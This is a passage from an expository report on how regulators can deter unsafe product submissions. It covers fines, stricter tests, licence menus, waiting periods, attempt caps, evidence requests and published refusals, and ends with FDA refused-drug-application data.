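Fines also give developers a reason to test in private before they apply. Suppose a developer can run one private test and then make one submission. With a fine of 83, it expects to gain about 13 if it applies directly. If it tests first and applies only after passing, it expects to gain about 29, minus the cost of the private test. If every developer did this, the regulator's net gain would rise from 150 to 345, because the private test works like the single rehearsal described earlier.

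### Stricter tests in place of fines

A regulator that cannot impose fines can deter unsafe products with a stricter test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give a drug example. A company pays $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. If the test is made strict enough that an ineffective drug passes only 0.5% of the time, the company again loses $5 million on average by running the trial.

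By the submission condition, a fine of about $42 million per failed trial would also deter the company. The fine would leave the pass rate of effective drugs at 80% and cost a company with an effective drug about $8 million on average. A stricter test that lowers the pass rate of ineffective drugs to 1%, the break-even point, would cut the pass rate of effective drugs to about 56%, assuming that the trial stays the same size and its result follows a normal distribution. But a fine protects the public only if the company has doubts about its drug, while a stricter test still protects the public when the company wrongly believes the drug works.

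Without a fine, an unsafe developer stays out if its chance of passing is at most c/V, the entry cost divided by the value of approval. Keeping the false-approval rate within this limit is the central rule in Bates and colleagues' model. With a fine of F, the limit rises to (c + F)/(V + F). The next table gives the fine needed at different pass rates when a round costs 5.

| Chance that an unsafe product passes | Approval worth 100 | Approval worth 1,000 | Approval worth 10,000 |
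|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 244 | 2,494 |
| 5% | 0 | 47 | 521 |
| 1% | 0 | 5 | 96 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Bates and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on how strong the evidence is. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which caps the developer's earnings at a level set by the trial result. The developer chooses a licence, then pays for and runs the trial. A developer with an unsafe product expects no profit exactly when the licence is worth, on average, no more than the entry cost. The licence's value divided by the entry cost is then an e-value, the payout on a fair $1 bet in the betting tests described earlier. In the running example, a developer that pays 5 could receive a licence worth 25 after a pass and nothing after a failure. An unsafe product would earn 5 on average, and a safe one 22.5.

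If the developer can choose any licence that meets this condition, its best choice pays the full value of the market if the result clears a bar that an unsafe product clears with probability c/V, and nothing otherwise. A developer with a more valuable market therefore chooses a stricter test for itself. The regulator doesn't need to know what approval is worth, whereas it would need to know this to set a fine.

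Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best worst-case result if and only if it leaves developers of unsafe products no expected profit. In the worst case, almost all products are unsafe, and any profit for their developers leads to net harm. A regulator with good reason to think unsafe products are rare might accept a looser menu.

They then apply the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, with a total trial cost of $50 million. The last column of this table adds the fine that the submission condition would require.

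| Evidence required (chance that a placebo passes) | Profit if approved | Expected profit from a placebo | Fine that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials (0.0625%) | $10 billion | −$44 million | none |
| Success in two trials (0.0625%) | $100 billion | $13 million | $13 million |
| Success in one stricter trial (0.5%) | $10 billion | about zero | about zero |
| Success in one stricter trial (0.5%) | $100 billion | $450 million | $452 million |
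| Success in either of two trials (4.94%) | $1 billion | −$1 million | none |
| Success in either of two trials (4.94%) | $10 billion | $444 million | $467 million |

The usual two-trial standard deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except for the most lucrative drugs, while the loosest standard fails to deter them for many ordinary ones. Bates and colleagues note that the loosest standard is laxer than typical FDA practice. They also leave out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. These also act as penalties, so the true profit from a placebo is probably lower than the table shows.

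### What the decision to apply reveals

The licence model assumes that developers know whether their products work. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, drop this assumption and find a limit on the share of approved products that are unsafe. The argument is short:

1. A developer applies only if it expects to at least break even, so its chance of passing is at least c/V.
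2. If an unsafe product passes with probability a, the chance that a product is unsafe and also passes is at most a.
3. Among products that pass, the share that are unsafe is therefore at most a divided by c/V, or aV/c.

They suggest setting a at roughly c/4V, which keeps the share of approvals that are false below 25%. For a drug worth $10 billion (V) with a $50 million trial (c), a is 0.125%, twice the rate under the two-trial standard. They conclude that the FDA could relax its standard for typical drugs, but that the standard may be too loose for drugs worth $100 billion.

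The limit can hold even if developers' beliefs are wrong. If the share of false approvals among a group of developers is above the limit, the group as a whole is losing money. Bates and colleagues argue that this can't be happening on a large scale, because drug companies stay in business. The argument would be weaker in a young industry whose investors accept losses for years.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) tightens the limit. A developer that is willing to apply can't be too doubtful about its product, but step 2 allows for one that is certain its product is unsafe. With an entry cost of 10, an approval worth 25 and a false-approval rate of 20%, the tighter limit is 37.5% instead of 50%, and it is lower still if the regulator knows how often effective products pass.

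### The best p-value threshold

A regulator that considers only false approvals will choose too strict a test. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also count effective products that never reach the market, including those whose developers decide not to apply. In their model, the developer knows how effective its product is, chooses the size of its trial, and pays a fixed cost plus a cost per participant. The regulator announces a p-value threshold and approves any product whose trial yields a p-value below it.

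Each approval threshold has a cutoff level of effectiveness above which developers apply, and loosening the threshold lowers the cutoff. At one critical threshold, the cutoff equals the effectiveness of existing products. Under any stricter threshold, every applicant's product is better than the existing ones, so there are no false approvals to prevent. Making the threshold stricter still only leads more developers of effective products not to apply, or the regulator to reject their products. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one. It may be looser if the regulator will accept some false approvals in order to approve a larger number of effective products.

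Their equations imply that the critical threshold equals the cost of the smallest permitted trial, including the fixed cost, divided by revenue, which is the same ratio as in Bates and colleagues' rule. A product that only matches existing ones passes with a probability equal to the threshold whatever the size of the trial, so its developer runs the cheapest trial allowed. The threshold doesn't depend on how common effective products are or on how the regulator weighs the two errors.

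Hossain and colleagues point out that a regulator could misread its own records. Loosening the threshold can raise the failure rate among effective products that apply, because it attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones and often fail. The regulator would see more effective products failing, even though fewer were being lost overall.

The paper compares the model with public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. For a cancer drug, it puts the median fixed cost at about $650 million and lifetime revenue at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion. With these figures, the critical threshold is close to the customary 0.05. At a revenue of $5 billion, it is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the customary threshold may keep out effective drugs with small markets, such as those for rare diseases. For heart drugs, 0.05 is also about right at the median revenue.

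This supports the model only weakly. Cost estimates for cancer drugs range from $150 million to $1 billion, so many thresholds would fit, and the FDA usually expects two successful trials rather than one. Bates and colleagues also take a very different view of what counts as a cost. For a drug worth $10 billion, a cost of $50 million implies a limit of 0.5%, while a cost of $650 million, which includes research and development, implies 6.5%. The larger figure is the right one for predicting whether a company will start work on a new drug. But according to an estimate in Bates and colleagues' 2023 paper, companies abandon some 30,000 candidates for every drug that enters the final phase of trials. A company with one of these candidates has already spent the development money, so only the cost of the trial can deter it. The lower figure therefore seems safer for setting a deterrent.

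### Rewards that grow over several tests

The rules so far apply to a single trial and don't cover a developer that can watch the results and stop when they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) identifies which rewards leave an unsafe developer with no expected profit, no matter when it stops.

If the developer collects one reward at the end, the exact requirement is that the reward divided by the entry cost be an e-process. In the running example, the developer pays 5 once, and each pass multiplies the value of its licence by 4.5 while each failure divides it by 8. Two straight passes raise the value to about 101. After an initial failure, the developer needs four passes to get above 100. An unsafe developer's licence is worth 5 on average at any stopping point, so the developer can expect at best to break even.

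Regulators sometimes grant rewards in stages, for example by letting a company sell to a few patients first. The rule is then stricter, because the regulator can't take back rewards the developer has already earned. If the regulator in the example paid out the highest licence value reached so far, an unsafe developer would receive 8.5 on average after two tests, for an entry cost of 5.

Chugg and colleagues solve this with milestone payments. By Ville's inequality, a payment of r when the evidence reaches a level of L costs the regulator at most r/L on average if the product is unsafe. The values of r/L for all the milestones must add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 5, the regulator could offer a single reward of 100 when the evidence reaches 20, or it could offer 8 at a level of 4 and a further 60 at a level of 20. The early payment uses up 2 of the 5, so a developer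 with a good product ends up with 68 instead of 100.

The developer in this model pays only once, however many tests follow. Chugg and colleagues treat this entry cost as the expense of setting up a research programme, and leave later costs to the developer's own calculations. The single payment also matters mathematically because it caps the developer's losses. If the developer paid for every round and could go on forever, its losses would have no limit. With endless money, it could behave like a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss and always comes out ahead in the end. The theorem that no stopping rule can beat a fair bet would then fail unless something else capped the losses.

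The earlier multi-round contract of Bates and colleagues includes a cost per round but fixes the number of rounds in advance. In each round, the developer's payment is added to its licence, and the result then multiplies the total. In the running example, a developer that pays 5 and fails has a licence of about 0.6. If it then pays another 5 and passes, its licence rises to about 25.

Adding an uncredited fine or testing cost to either contract can only make an unsafe developer worse off, so the deterrent still works. Starting again with a new entry fee is no more profitable than the first attempt. But a developer that wants approval for reasons other than profit could keep paying, and its chance of a false approval would build up as before. The regulator would still need an error budget for such developers.

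These contracts protect the regulator but guarantee little to developers with good products. In Chugg and colleagues' simulations, simple strategies earned such developers at least 98% of the best possible reward when each round of delay reduced the reward's value by 0.5%, but one of the strategies earned only 63% when each round reduced it by 10%. Licences that limit profits would be a big change for drug regulation, since the FDA doesn't limit them. A regulator could instead vary how widely the developer may sell the product.

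### Cautious, poor and rich developers

The submission condition assumes that a developer cares only about its average gain. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that most companies are risk-averse, meaning that they weigh a large loss more heavily than an equal gain. Bates and colleagues had already shown that a risk-averse developer will also stay out if the average profit from an unsafe product is zero or less. But some developers with good products may stay out too.

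Suppose that developers value their wealth by its logarithm, a standard form of risk aversion that Shi and colleagues discuss. The table gives the fine above which each developer in the running example stops applying when approval is worth 100 and each round costs 5.

| Developer's wealth | Knows its product is unsafe | Gives its product an even chance | Knows its product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
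| 200 | 13.5 | 71 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 100 | 553 |
| 10,000 | 18.6 | 110 | 811 |
| indifferent to risk | 18.75 | 111 | 850 |

The fine of 83 that seemed ideal earlier would stop a small firm from applying if its product had an even chance of being safe, even though the regulator would gain from letting it try. A large firm with the same product would still apply. Setting the same fine for every firm can therefore favour large firms.

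Very poor firms have the opposite problem, because they can't lose money they don't have. Suppose an unsure developer has 60 units, each round costs 5, and the fine is 40. After one failure it has 15 left, so if it fails again it can pay only 10 of the second fine. The full fine would be enough to make it stop, but with only 10 to pay, a 14% chance of passing justifies a second attempt, and its actual chance is 28%. Shi and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the developer can cover its costs. Liability has the same weakness, and a rich company might exploit it by applying through a subsidiary with few assets. Collecting the fine in advance as a deposit would prevent this, but it would also exclude poor firms with safe products unless investors would lend to them.

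The fine fails to deter a firm when approval is worth much more than the regulator assumed, or when the law caps fines far below that value. If approval is worth 1,000, for example, a developer with an unsafe product still gains about 129 per round at a fine of 83. A firm's wealth alone doesn't make it hard to deter.

### When tests are noisy and approvals differ in value

If approval were worth the same to everyone, some fine would always separate safe products from unsafe ones, provided that safe products pass more often than unsafe ones. The range of fines that works is narrow when the test is poor. If safe products pass only 30% of the time, the fine has to be between 18.75 and about 36.

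Approval is worth far more to some developers than to others. The fine has to be about 244 to keep out an unsafe product whose approval is worth 1,000. With the usual test, this fine also keeps out every safe product whose approval is worth less than about 33, and that cutoff rises to about 254 if safe products pass only half the time. A large uniform fine is therefore hardest on safe products with small markets, the same group that Hossain and colleagues worry about under strict thresholds. Scaling the fine to the value of approval would help, but would give developers a reason to understate that value.

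Regulators could instead let developers choose from a menu of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies menus in which each option combines a test threshold, an entry cost and a reward. It shows that a well-designed menu leads each developer to pick the test the regulator would have chosen for that developer had it known the developer's private beliefs. Such a menu can cost the regulator hardly any more than a single test.

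A fine can serve the same purpose, because it is equivalent to a higher entry cost and a higher reward. Suppose the regulator in the running example offers two options. A developer can ask for approval after passing one test and risk a fine of 60, or it can run two tests at a cost of 10, pass both, and risk no fine. A developer that believes its product has a 0.95 probability of being safe expects 73 from the first option and 67 from the second, so it accepts the risk of a fine. A developer that puts the probability at 0.5 expects 23 from the first and 32.5 from the second, so it chooses the two tests. A developer that knows its product is unsafe expects to lose money on either option, so it doesn't apply. McClellan's fast track sorts developers similarly, but uses thresholds instead of money.

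The guarantee in Shi and colleagues' 2025 paper assumes developers are indifferent to risk, and its strongest form requires the regulator to control both the entry cost and the reward. Regulators usually don't control a product's market value or the full cost of testing it.

### When the regulator should pay instead

The formula for the ideal fine can also give a negative number. If a round in the running example costs 60 instead of 5, the result is (48 − 60)/0.52, or about −23. Developers whose products are worth testing would then not submit evidence unless the regulator paid them. The regulator would not need a fine to deter developers with unsafe products, who would already lose 40 per round on average.

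Artola Velasco and colleagues argue for paying developers, because trials are so expensive that developers may not test products with a small chance of very large social benefits. In the example where each round costs 60, a developer with an even chance of a safe product expects to lose 5 by applying. Their refund of half the cost on approval turns this into an expected gain of 11.5. A developer with an unsafe product still expects to lose 34, because it rarely passes and so rarely gets the refund.

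If the developer's testing plan stays the same, a larger refund only costs the regulator more. The refund is useful when it changes the plan, by persuading the developer to start testing or to continue after a disappointing result. The regulator therefore needs some idea of how confident developers are.

The arguments for fines and for refunds assume different things about what developers know. Bates and colleagues design licences to deter companies that know their drugs are ineffective. In Artola Velasco and colleagues' model, nobody knows whether the product works, so the model has no such company to deter. The regulator in that model also caps each ineffective product's chance of approval, whatever the refund. But the refund may attract more ineffective products, which can increase the total number of false approvals.

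Refunds and fines can be combined. If a round costs 5, refunding the full cost on approval raises the fine needed to deter an unsafe developer only slightly, from 18.75 to 20. Refunding it whatever the result would be riskier, because the necessary fine would rise to 25 and, without a fine, an unsafe developer could keep applying at no cost.

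## Waiting periods, lost access and requests for more evidence

A regulator that cannot fine developers can still penalise a failed round by deciding when, and on what terms, they may submit again. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols*, model a regulator that sees only the outcomes of public tests, not a product's true quality. The regulator commits to a testing threshold that depends on past outcomes, and the developer chooses how much effort to make and whether to submit. They find that such a rule can encourage effort and make developers more selective about what they submit. They also analyse timeouts, and conclude that future access to testing can substitute for directly observing what the developer knows.

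### What a timeout costs

The submission condition for fines gives a rough idea of how a timeout can work. Suppose a developer finishes one new product a year, knows whether it is safe, and may submit it once. Half the products are safe, approval is worth 100, a round costs 5, and the developer discounts next year's income by 10%. After a failed round, the regulator accepts no submissions from the developer for a year, and any product finished during that year is lost.

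If the developer submits only safe products, its future submissions are worth about 407. A timeout that takes away a year of access costs it about 37, roughly double the fine of 18.75 needed to keep out an unsafe product. A safe product fails only one time in ten, so the timeout costs its developer less than 4 on average, and the developer still applies.

A timeout has less effect on a developer with fewer products. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of finishing a product in any year, a year's lost access costs it less than 8, and the regulator needs a three-year timeout to deter unsafe submissions. A developer with one product and no plans for another loses nothing. Fines have a similar limit, because they are weak against firms with little money.

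A fine only transfers money from one party to another. A timeout mostly hurts the developer, but it also deprives the public of the safe products that the developer would have submitted during that time.

### Waiting with the same product

A milder rule makes the developer wait before resubmitting the refused product but leaves its other products alone. Let p be the chance of passing a round, V the value of approval, c the cost of a round and δ the share of a payoff's value that remains after the wait. If the developer keeps resubmitting until it wins approval, its expected gain is

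(pV − c) / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

A longer wait makes this smaller but never negative, so a developer that would submit once without a waiting period will also submit with one. In the running example, an unsafe product is worth 75 to its developer if it can resubmit immediately, 54 with a one-year wait and 21 with a ten-year wait.

A one-year wait after each failed round delays unsafe products by four years on average and safe ones by about six weeks. If the regulator judges each round separately, though, every unsafe product still gets approved eventually. With a 10% discount rate, the delay reduces the regulator's loss from 1,000 units per 1,000 products to about 577. One honest test per product would instead give the regulator a gain of 150 units.

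A wait can deter a developer that has something else to do with its product. In the model of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, an author can submit a paper to a prestigious conference or to a venue that accepts everything. Acceptance at the conference is worth V times as much as acceptance at the other venue, and each round of delay multiplies the value of both by η. An author who knows the paper's quality submits it to the conference if its chance of acceptance in each round is above

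(1 − η) / (V − η).

With V = 3, the author needs a 13% chance of acceptance if η is 0.7, and a 20% chance if a longer delay lowers η to 0.5. The delay discourages weak papers because a rejection also postpones publication at the easier venue. An AI developer might be in a similar position if it could release a weaker version immediately but would have to hold that version back while seeking approval for the full one.

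Zhang and colleagues point out that slow reviews and onerous formatting rules could help a conference, but do not recommend either because their analysis mostly leaves out submitting authors' interests. Delays hurt everyone who submits, including unlucky authors with good papers.

### Caps on the number of attempts

One might expect a limit on resubmissions to discourage weak applicants. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model it does not. If an author may submit at most T times and the chance of acceptance in each round is P, the expected gain over the easier venue is

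[VP / (1 − η(1 − P)) − 1] × [1 − (η(1 − P))^T].

The second bracket is always positive and the first does not contain T, so the cap changes how much the author gains but not whether submitting is worthwhile. If one attempt is worthwhile, the author will use every attempt allowed. Otherwise, the author will make none.

The effective threshold in this result is the quality above which authors submit. Without a cap, it is also the quality of the weakest papers accepted, because authors resubmit until they succeed, but with a cap some submitted papers are never accepted. This difference matters a great deal for a safety regulator. In the running example, an unsafe product has a 20% chance of approval with one attempt, 36% with two and 49% with three. A cap of one gives the regulator a net gain of 150, the same as one honest test per product, even though every developer still applies. If developers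 know whether their products are safe, as authors in this model know the quality of their papers, a suitable fine does much better because it keeps unsafe products out altogether.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The author knows the paper's quality exactly, so a rejection teaches nothing.
- Each round brings new, independent reviews, and the conference applies the same standard every time.
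- A rejection costs the author nothing except time.
- The paper stays the same from one round to the next.

Few of these fit a safety regulator well. Developers are often unsure whether their products are safe, and they learn from refusals. When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who were unsure of their papers' quality, some submitted once and gave up after three negative reviews. Two safety tests of the same product may also miss the same problems, and a refusal can upset investors.

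The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because developers can repair products. Suppose a developer knows its product is unsafe but could make it safe with a repair that costs 20 and takes a year. With unlimited attempts and no waiting period, its best strategy is to keep submitting the unsafe version. With a cap of one or two, it repairs the product before submitting anything. With a cap of three, it tries the unsafe version once and then makes the repair. This example is not part of Zhang and colleagues' model. In it, a low cap does change what developers submit, because a failed round uses up an attempt that would be more valuable after the repair.

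A cap disadvantages developers whose safe products fail by chance, or who need to make several honest repairs. In the running example, a cap of one excludes 10% of safe products, and a cap of two excludes 1%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated conferences that could change their standard from round to round. The policies that produced the highest quality tended to be strict in the first two rounds and more lenient later. People with weak papers did not submit them or soon gave up, so the papers still coming back were mostly good. This pattern is the opposite of an error budget, which makes later attempts harder. The conference relies on weak applicants giving up, whereas an error budget also protects against applicants that keep trying. The simulation is limited evidence for leniency, because the researchers fixed the standard for the last two of its five rounds in advance.

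### Asking for more evidence after good news

A regulator can also ask for another test before it decides. In *When to Request Evidence?*, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026) study when it should do so, with liver transplants as their main example. In the United States, a patient's place on the waiting list depends largely on a score calculated from laboratory results, and sicker patients get higher priority. Transplant centres must update the score every week for the sickest patients and every one, three or twelve months for the others, but may report a new score earlier.

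Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez cite a 2021 analysis by Gordon and colleagues of the transplant records. It found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but tended to wait until the end of the permitted period to report changes that lowered it.

The model has two periods, and the regulator decides whether to approve at the end of the second. The product (or patient) is in a good or a bad state, which can change between periods. The regulator wants to approve only if the final state is good, while the developer always wants approval. A test reveals the current state but costs both sides something. The developer sometimes learns the state by chance without this test, for example when a patient falls ill and doctors run tests anyway.

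A regulator that ignored the developer's incentives would save money by waiting. When tests are neither very cheap nor very expensive, it would request none in the first period, and request one in the second only if it had received no result by then. A developer can exploit this schedule:

1. It runs an early test that nobody asked for.
2. If the result is good, it submits it. The regulator then requests no further test, and the developer can conceal any bad news that arrives later.
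3. If the result is bad, it says nothing and hopes that favourable evidence turns up by chance.

The regulator can refuse a developer that fails to supply a requested test. If the regulator requested nothing, it cannot penalise the developer for staying silent, because it does not know whether any result exists.

Let c be the developer's cost of a test, π the chance of learning the state without one, ρ the chance that the state stays the same, and μ the chance that it starts out good. When the developer's costs are also in a middle range, the early test pays if

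c/(1 − π) < (1 − ρ)[μ − (1 − μ)(1 − π)]/π.

Suppose μ and ρ are both 0.8, π is 0.2, and a test costs the developer 20% of the value of approval. The left side is then 0.25 and the right side 0.64, so the developer runs the extra test. The regulator's best rule is to request a second test after a good report or no report, but not after a bad one, and to approve only if it sees a good result in the second period. The next table applies the model to 1,000 products with these numbers.

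| Rule and developer's behaviour | Tests run | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test only after no report, and the developer complies | 800 | 26 | 6 |
| Second test only after no report, and the developer tests early and selects | 1,000 | 160 | 32 |
| Second test after a good report or no report | 960 | 0 | 6 |

The regulator most needs another test after a good early report, because the developer then has a reason to hide later bad news. After a bad report, the developer already has a strong reason to submit any good news it finds. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest that transplant authorities could require the next update sooner after a report that raises a patient's priority.

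When tests are expensive for the regulator and early testing is not worthwhile for the developer, the regulator may do better to approve after a good first report and ignore anything later. If tests cost the developer nothing, the regulator has to ignore every result it did not request. Otherwise the developer would always test and submit only the good results.

This tool screens out bad products, but it requires developers with good early results to prove themselves again and the regulator to pay its share of each test. McClellan's falling threshold also requires less of a developer after bad news, but its purpose is to keep the developer from giving up. The argument for repeated requests is strongest when safety can change between tests, as it could if a developer updates an AI system after testing it. The model also assumes that each test is perfectly accurate and that the decision date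 is fixed.

### Who waits during a probation

Instead of requesting single tests, the regulator can put a product on probation and monitor it for proof of safety, which leads to approval, or for proof of danger, which leads to refusal. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) analyses this approach mainly for employers and new workers, but mentions regulators' audits of firms as another application. A developer with an unsafe product can pay to make it look safe.

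That possibility limits how intensively the regulator can test. Suppose approval is worth 100 to the developer, refusal costs it 20, and imitation costs 30 a year. If staying on probation is worth 70 to a developer with an unsafe product, that developer would gain 30 by passing and lose 90 by failing. A test for safety can then pass a safe product at most once a year on average, because more frequent passes would make imitation worthwhile. For the same reason, a test for danger can catch an unsafe product at most once every three years on average. If staying on probation is worth only 10, the limits are once every three years for the safety test and once a year for the danger test.

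The regulator's choice of test determines which products wait. When the regulator looks only for proof of safety, it approves safe products sooner but leaves unsafe ones on probation. When it looks only for proof of danger, it removes unsafe products sooner but leaves safe ones waiting. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, a product that enters probation eventually gets the right decision, but only after a delay. When imitation is cheap and probation is expensive, the regulator does better by deciding immediately, even though it might make an error.

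Long probations are also hard to maintain in the model. A regulator that has committed to one may keep looking for proof of danger at the same intensity even after a long record without incidents has made it almost certain that the product is safe. By then it would rather approve the product, and it waits only because it promised to. A regulator that imposes a fixed timeout may be similarly tempted to lift it early when a barred developer returns with strong evidence.

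### Publishing refusals

A refusal harms the applicant more if investors, customers or other regulators learn of it. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (*Fear of Rejection?*, 2013) asked why certifiers such as academic journals and rating agencies rarely publish the names of those they turn down. In their model, a seller does not know the quality of its product. The seller can go straight to an easy certifier, or first try a demanding one that passes only high-quality products. If the demanding certifier refuses, the seller goes to the easy one a period later. Buyers see the final certificate but may not know about the earlier refusal.

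Suppose a high-quality product is worth 100 to buyers and a low-quality one 20, 40% of products are high-quality, and a period's delay reduces the seller's payoff by 10%. If every seller went directly to the easy certifier, its certificate would be worth the average, 52. But when refusals are secret, a seller could expect about 68 by trying the demanding certifier first, so every seller does this. Only refused products then reach the easy certifier, and buyers pay 20 for them. The average seller ends up with 50.8.

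If refusals are public, a seller that tries the demanding certifier first can expect only 50.8, so sellers go straight to the easy one and get 52. Farhi and colleagues find that requiring refusals to be published never hurts sellers as a group if they settle on the outcome that is best for them, even though each seller would prefer to hide its own refusal. Buyers may gain or lose, and they learn less about quality because good and bad products now carry the same certificate.

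Publishing refusals works as a penalty because a refused seller gets 20 instead of 52, a loss of 32. After discounting, the expected loss is about 3 for a seller with a 0.9 chance of passing the demanding test and about 17 for a seller with a 0.4 chance. Farhi and colleagues use this difference to explain why a profit-seeking certifier would not publish refusals, since publication is a poor way to charge confident sellers more. A safety regulator might want publication because it most discourages the applicants who are least likely to pass.

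Publishing refusals, as the FDA now does, therefore screens in much the same way as a fine, but the regulator cannot set the size of the penalty. It could be very large for a start-up looking for investors and close to zero for a firm whose refusal is already common knowledge. Developers of safe products that fail by chance are penalized too. Publication also gives the public information, which a timeout does not.

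In an extension of the model, sellers can invest in quality, and publishing refusals can reduce that investment. Sellers that avoid the demanding certifier gain nothing from a better product, because they earn the same with the easy certificate whether quality is high or low. Investment may not fall in this way with a single regulator and a single standard, because developers have no easier route. It could fall if the regulator offered both restricted and full release, and developers settled for restricted release to avoid a public refusal.

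### Refusals that name a repair

A regulator can refuse outright or tell the developer what to fix. After one failure in the running example, a repaired product that passes a new test should be approved only if the repair had at least about a one-in-three chance of working. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of finding and fixing the fault alone, but a 60% chance if the regulator names it. After a later pass, the probability that the product is safe would be 65% without the regulator's help and 89% with it. The pass would therefore justify approval only if the regulator had named the fault, and resubmitting after an outright refusal would waste both sides' time.

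In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and Walsh (2026) examine when a decision-maker benefits from offering such a path. In their example, Apple gives only some rejected applicants for its credit card a list of steps, such as paying off a debt, and issues the card if they complete them. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had obtained the card this way.

In the model, the repair makes every applicant somewhat better and is no more of a burden for good applicants than for bad ones. The best policy is to reject applicants with low scores, offer the repair to those with middle scores and accept those with high scores, unless the repair is good enough to make up for a bad applicant's faults or so demanding that no bad applicant completes it.

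Suppose developers of 80% of safe products and 40% of unsafe ones would complete a required repair, and each completed repair makes the product worth 0.1 units more to the regulator. With the usual gains and losses, the regulator should refuse products whose probability of being safe is below 0.57, approve those above 0.94, and require a repair for those in between. Without the repair option, it would approve products at 0.75 or above.

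A product that has passed one honest test stands at 0.82, so it would now need a repair. Of the 550 such products in every 1,000, the regulator would approve 360 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones, compared with 450 and 100 before. The regulator's net gain would rise from 150 to 280. Required repairs therefore screen out some unsafe products and improve the rest. But developers that would have won approval immediately now have to pay for a repair, and the developers of 90 safe products give up. Developers with products between 0.57 and 0.75 benefit, because they would otherwise have had no chance of approval.

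Olckers and Walsh accept everyone who completes the repair. A safety regulator would probably also want a new test, because a developer could satisfy the stated requirement without making the product safe.

Useful advice also makes a refusal less unpleasant. *When and Where To Submit A Paper* (Luo, 2024) studies a researcher who learns from rejections and whose paper may improve with referees' comments. In one example, acceptance at the better of two journals is worth five times as much as acceptance at the other, but the lesser journal's comments are twice as likely to turn a bad paper into a good one. A researcher who thinks the paper has less than about a 59% chance of being good should submit to the lesser journal first, partly for the comments.

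Developers might use a regulator in the same way, by submitting an unfinished product to find out what is wrong with it. If the advice in a refusal is worth A to the developer, a failed round costs it F − A instead of F, so the fine needed to keep out a known unsafe product rises from 18.75 to 18.75 + A. The regulator could avoid this increase by giving the same advice before the developer applies, so that the developer doesn't have to fail a round to get it.

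## What refused drug applications show

The FDA has refused and reconsidered drug applications for decades, and researchers have used its files to study what companies do after a refusal. Companies usually change something before they resubmit, and the FDA charges them almost nothing for failing, so the files are better evidence about repairs, delay and publicity than about fines.

### The steps after a refusal

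Federal regulations (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*) give the FDA 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it. Otherwise the agency reviews it in full, normally within 180 days of receipt, and sends either an approval or a complete response letter, its name for a refusal. Until 2008 the FDA sorted refused applications into two grades, using "approvable" and "not approvable" letters. Its *Complete Response Letter Final Rule* replaced both with the complete response letter.

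The letter lists every deficiency the FDA has found and, when possible, recommends how to fix it. The agency also offers a meeting to discuss what approval would require. But if the data are clearly inadequate, the FDA may send the letter without inspecting factories or reviewing the proposed label, so a company that fixes everything on the list can still face new objections.

The company can then resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse. Withdrawing does not count against a later application. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but it grants any reasonable request for more time. These rules set no minimum wait before resubmitting and no limit on the number of rounds.

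A resubmission has to address all the deficiencies in the letter. The FDA's *Classifying Resubmissions of Original NDAs, BLAs, and Efficacy Supplements* (2024), a staff manual, sorts resubmissions into two classes. Class 1 resubmissions contain only small items, such as a revised label, a safety update or a minor re-analysis of old data, and staff review them within two months. All others are Class 2, including any that require the FDA to reinspect a factory or consult outside advisers, and their review takes up to six months. The review period doesn't start until staff agree that the response is complete.

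A company therefore can't send the same file back and hope for a luckier result, as the repeated-attempt formula describes. It would also have trouble hiding a bad trial, because the FDA already holds the file from the earlier round and may refuse an application that omits a company-sponsored study without explanation. At least under the written rules, drug approval is much closer to the models with visible testing than to those with hidden testing.

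### What a failed round costs

According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. If the agency reviews the application and refuses it, for example because the evidence falls short, the company can resubmit without paying again. If the agency refuses to file the application because it is incomplete, the company gets back 75% of the fee but must pay the fee again to resubmit, so the failed attempt costs it about $1.15 million.

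That $1.15 million is the closest thing the system has to a fine, and it is tiny compared with the value of most approvals. If approval is worth $1 billion, even the full application fee would deter only a company with less than a 0.5% chance of success. Trials cost far more than the fee, but a company has already paid for them by the time it applies.

Delay is more expensive. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) found that drugs approved after an initial refusal were approved a median of 435 days after the first refusal letter. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a delay of that length reduces the value of an approval by about 11%, or roughly $107 million for an approval worth $1 billion. The true penalty is probably smaller, because some of those days were spent on work that a more careful company would have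 done before applying. A company that applies too early mainly loses the time the FDA spends on the failed review and on the extra one.

### How many applications succeed later

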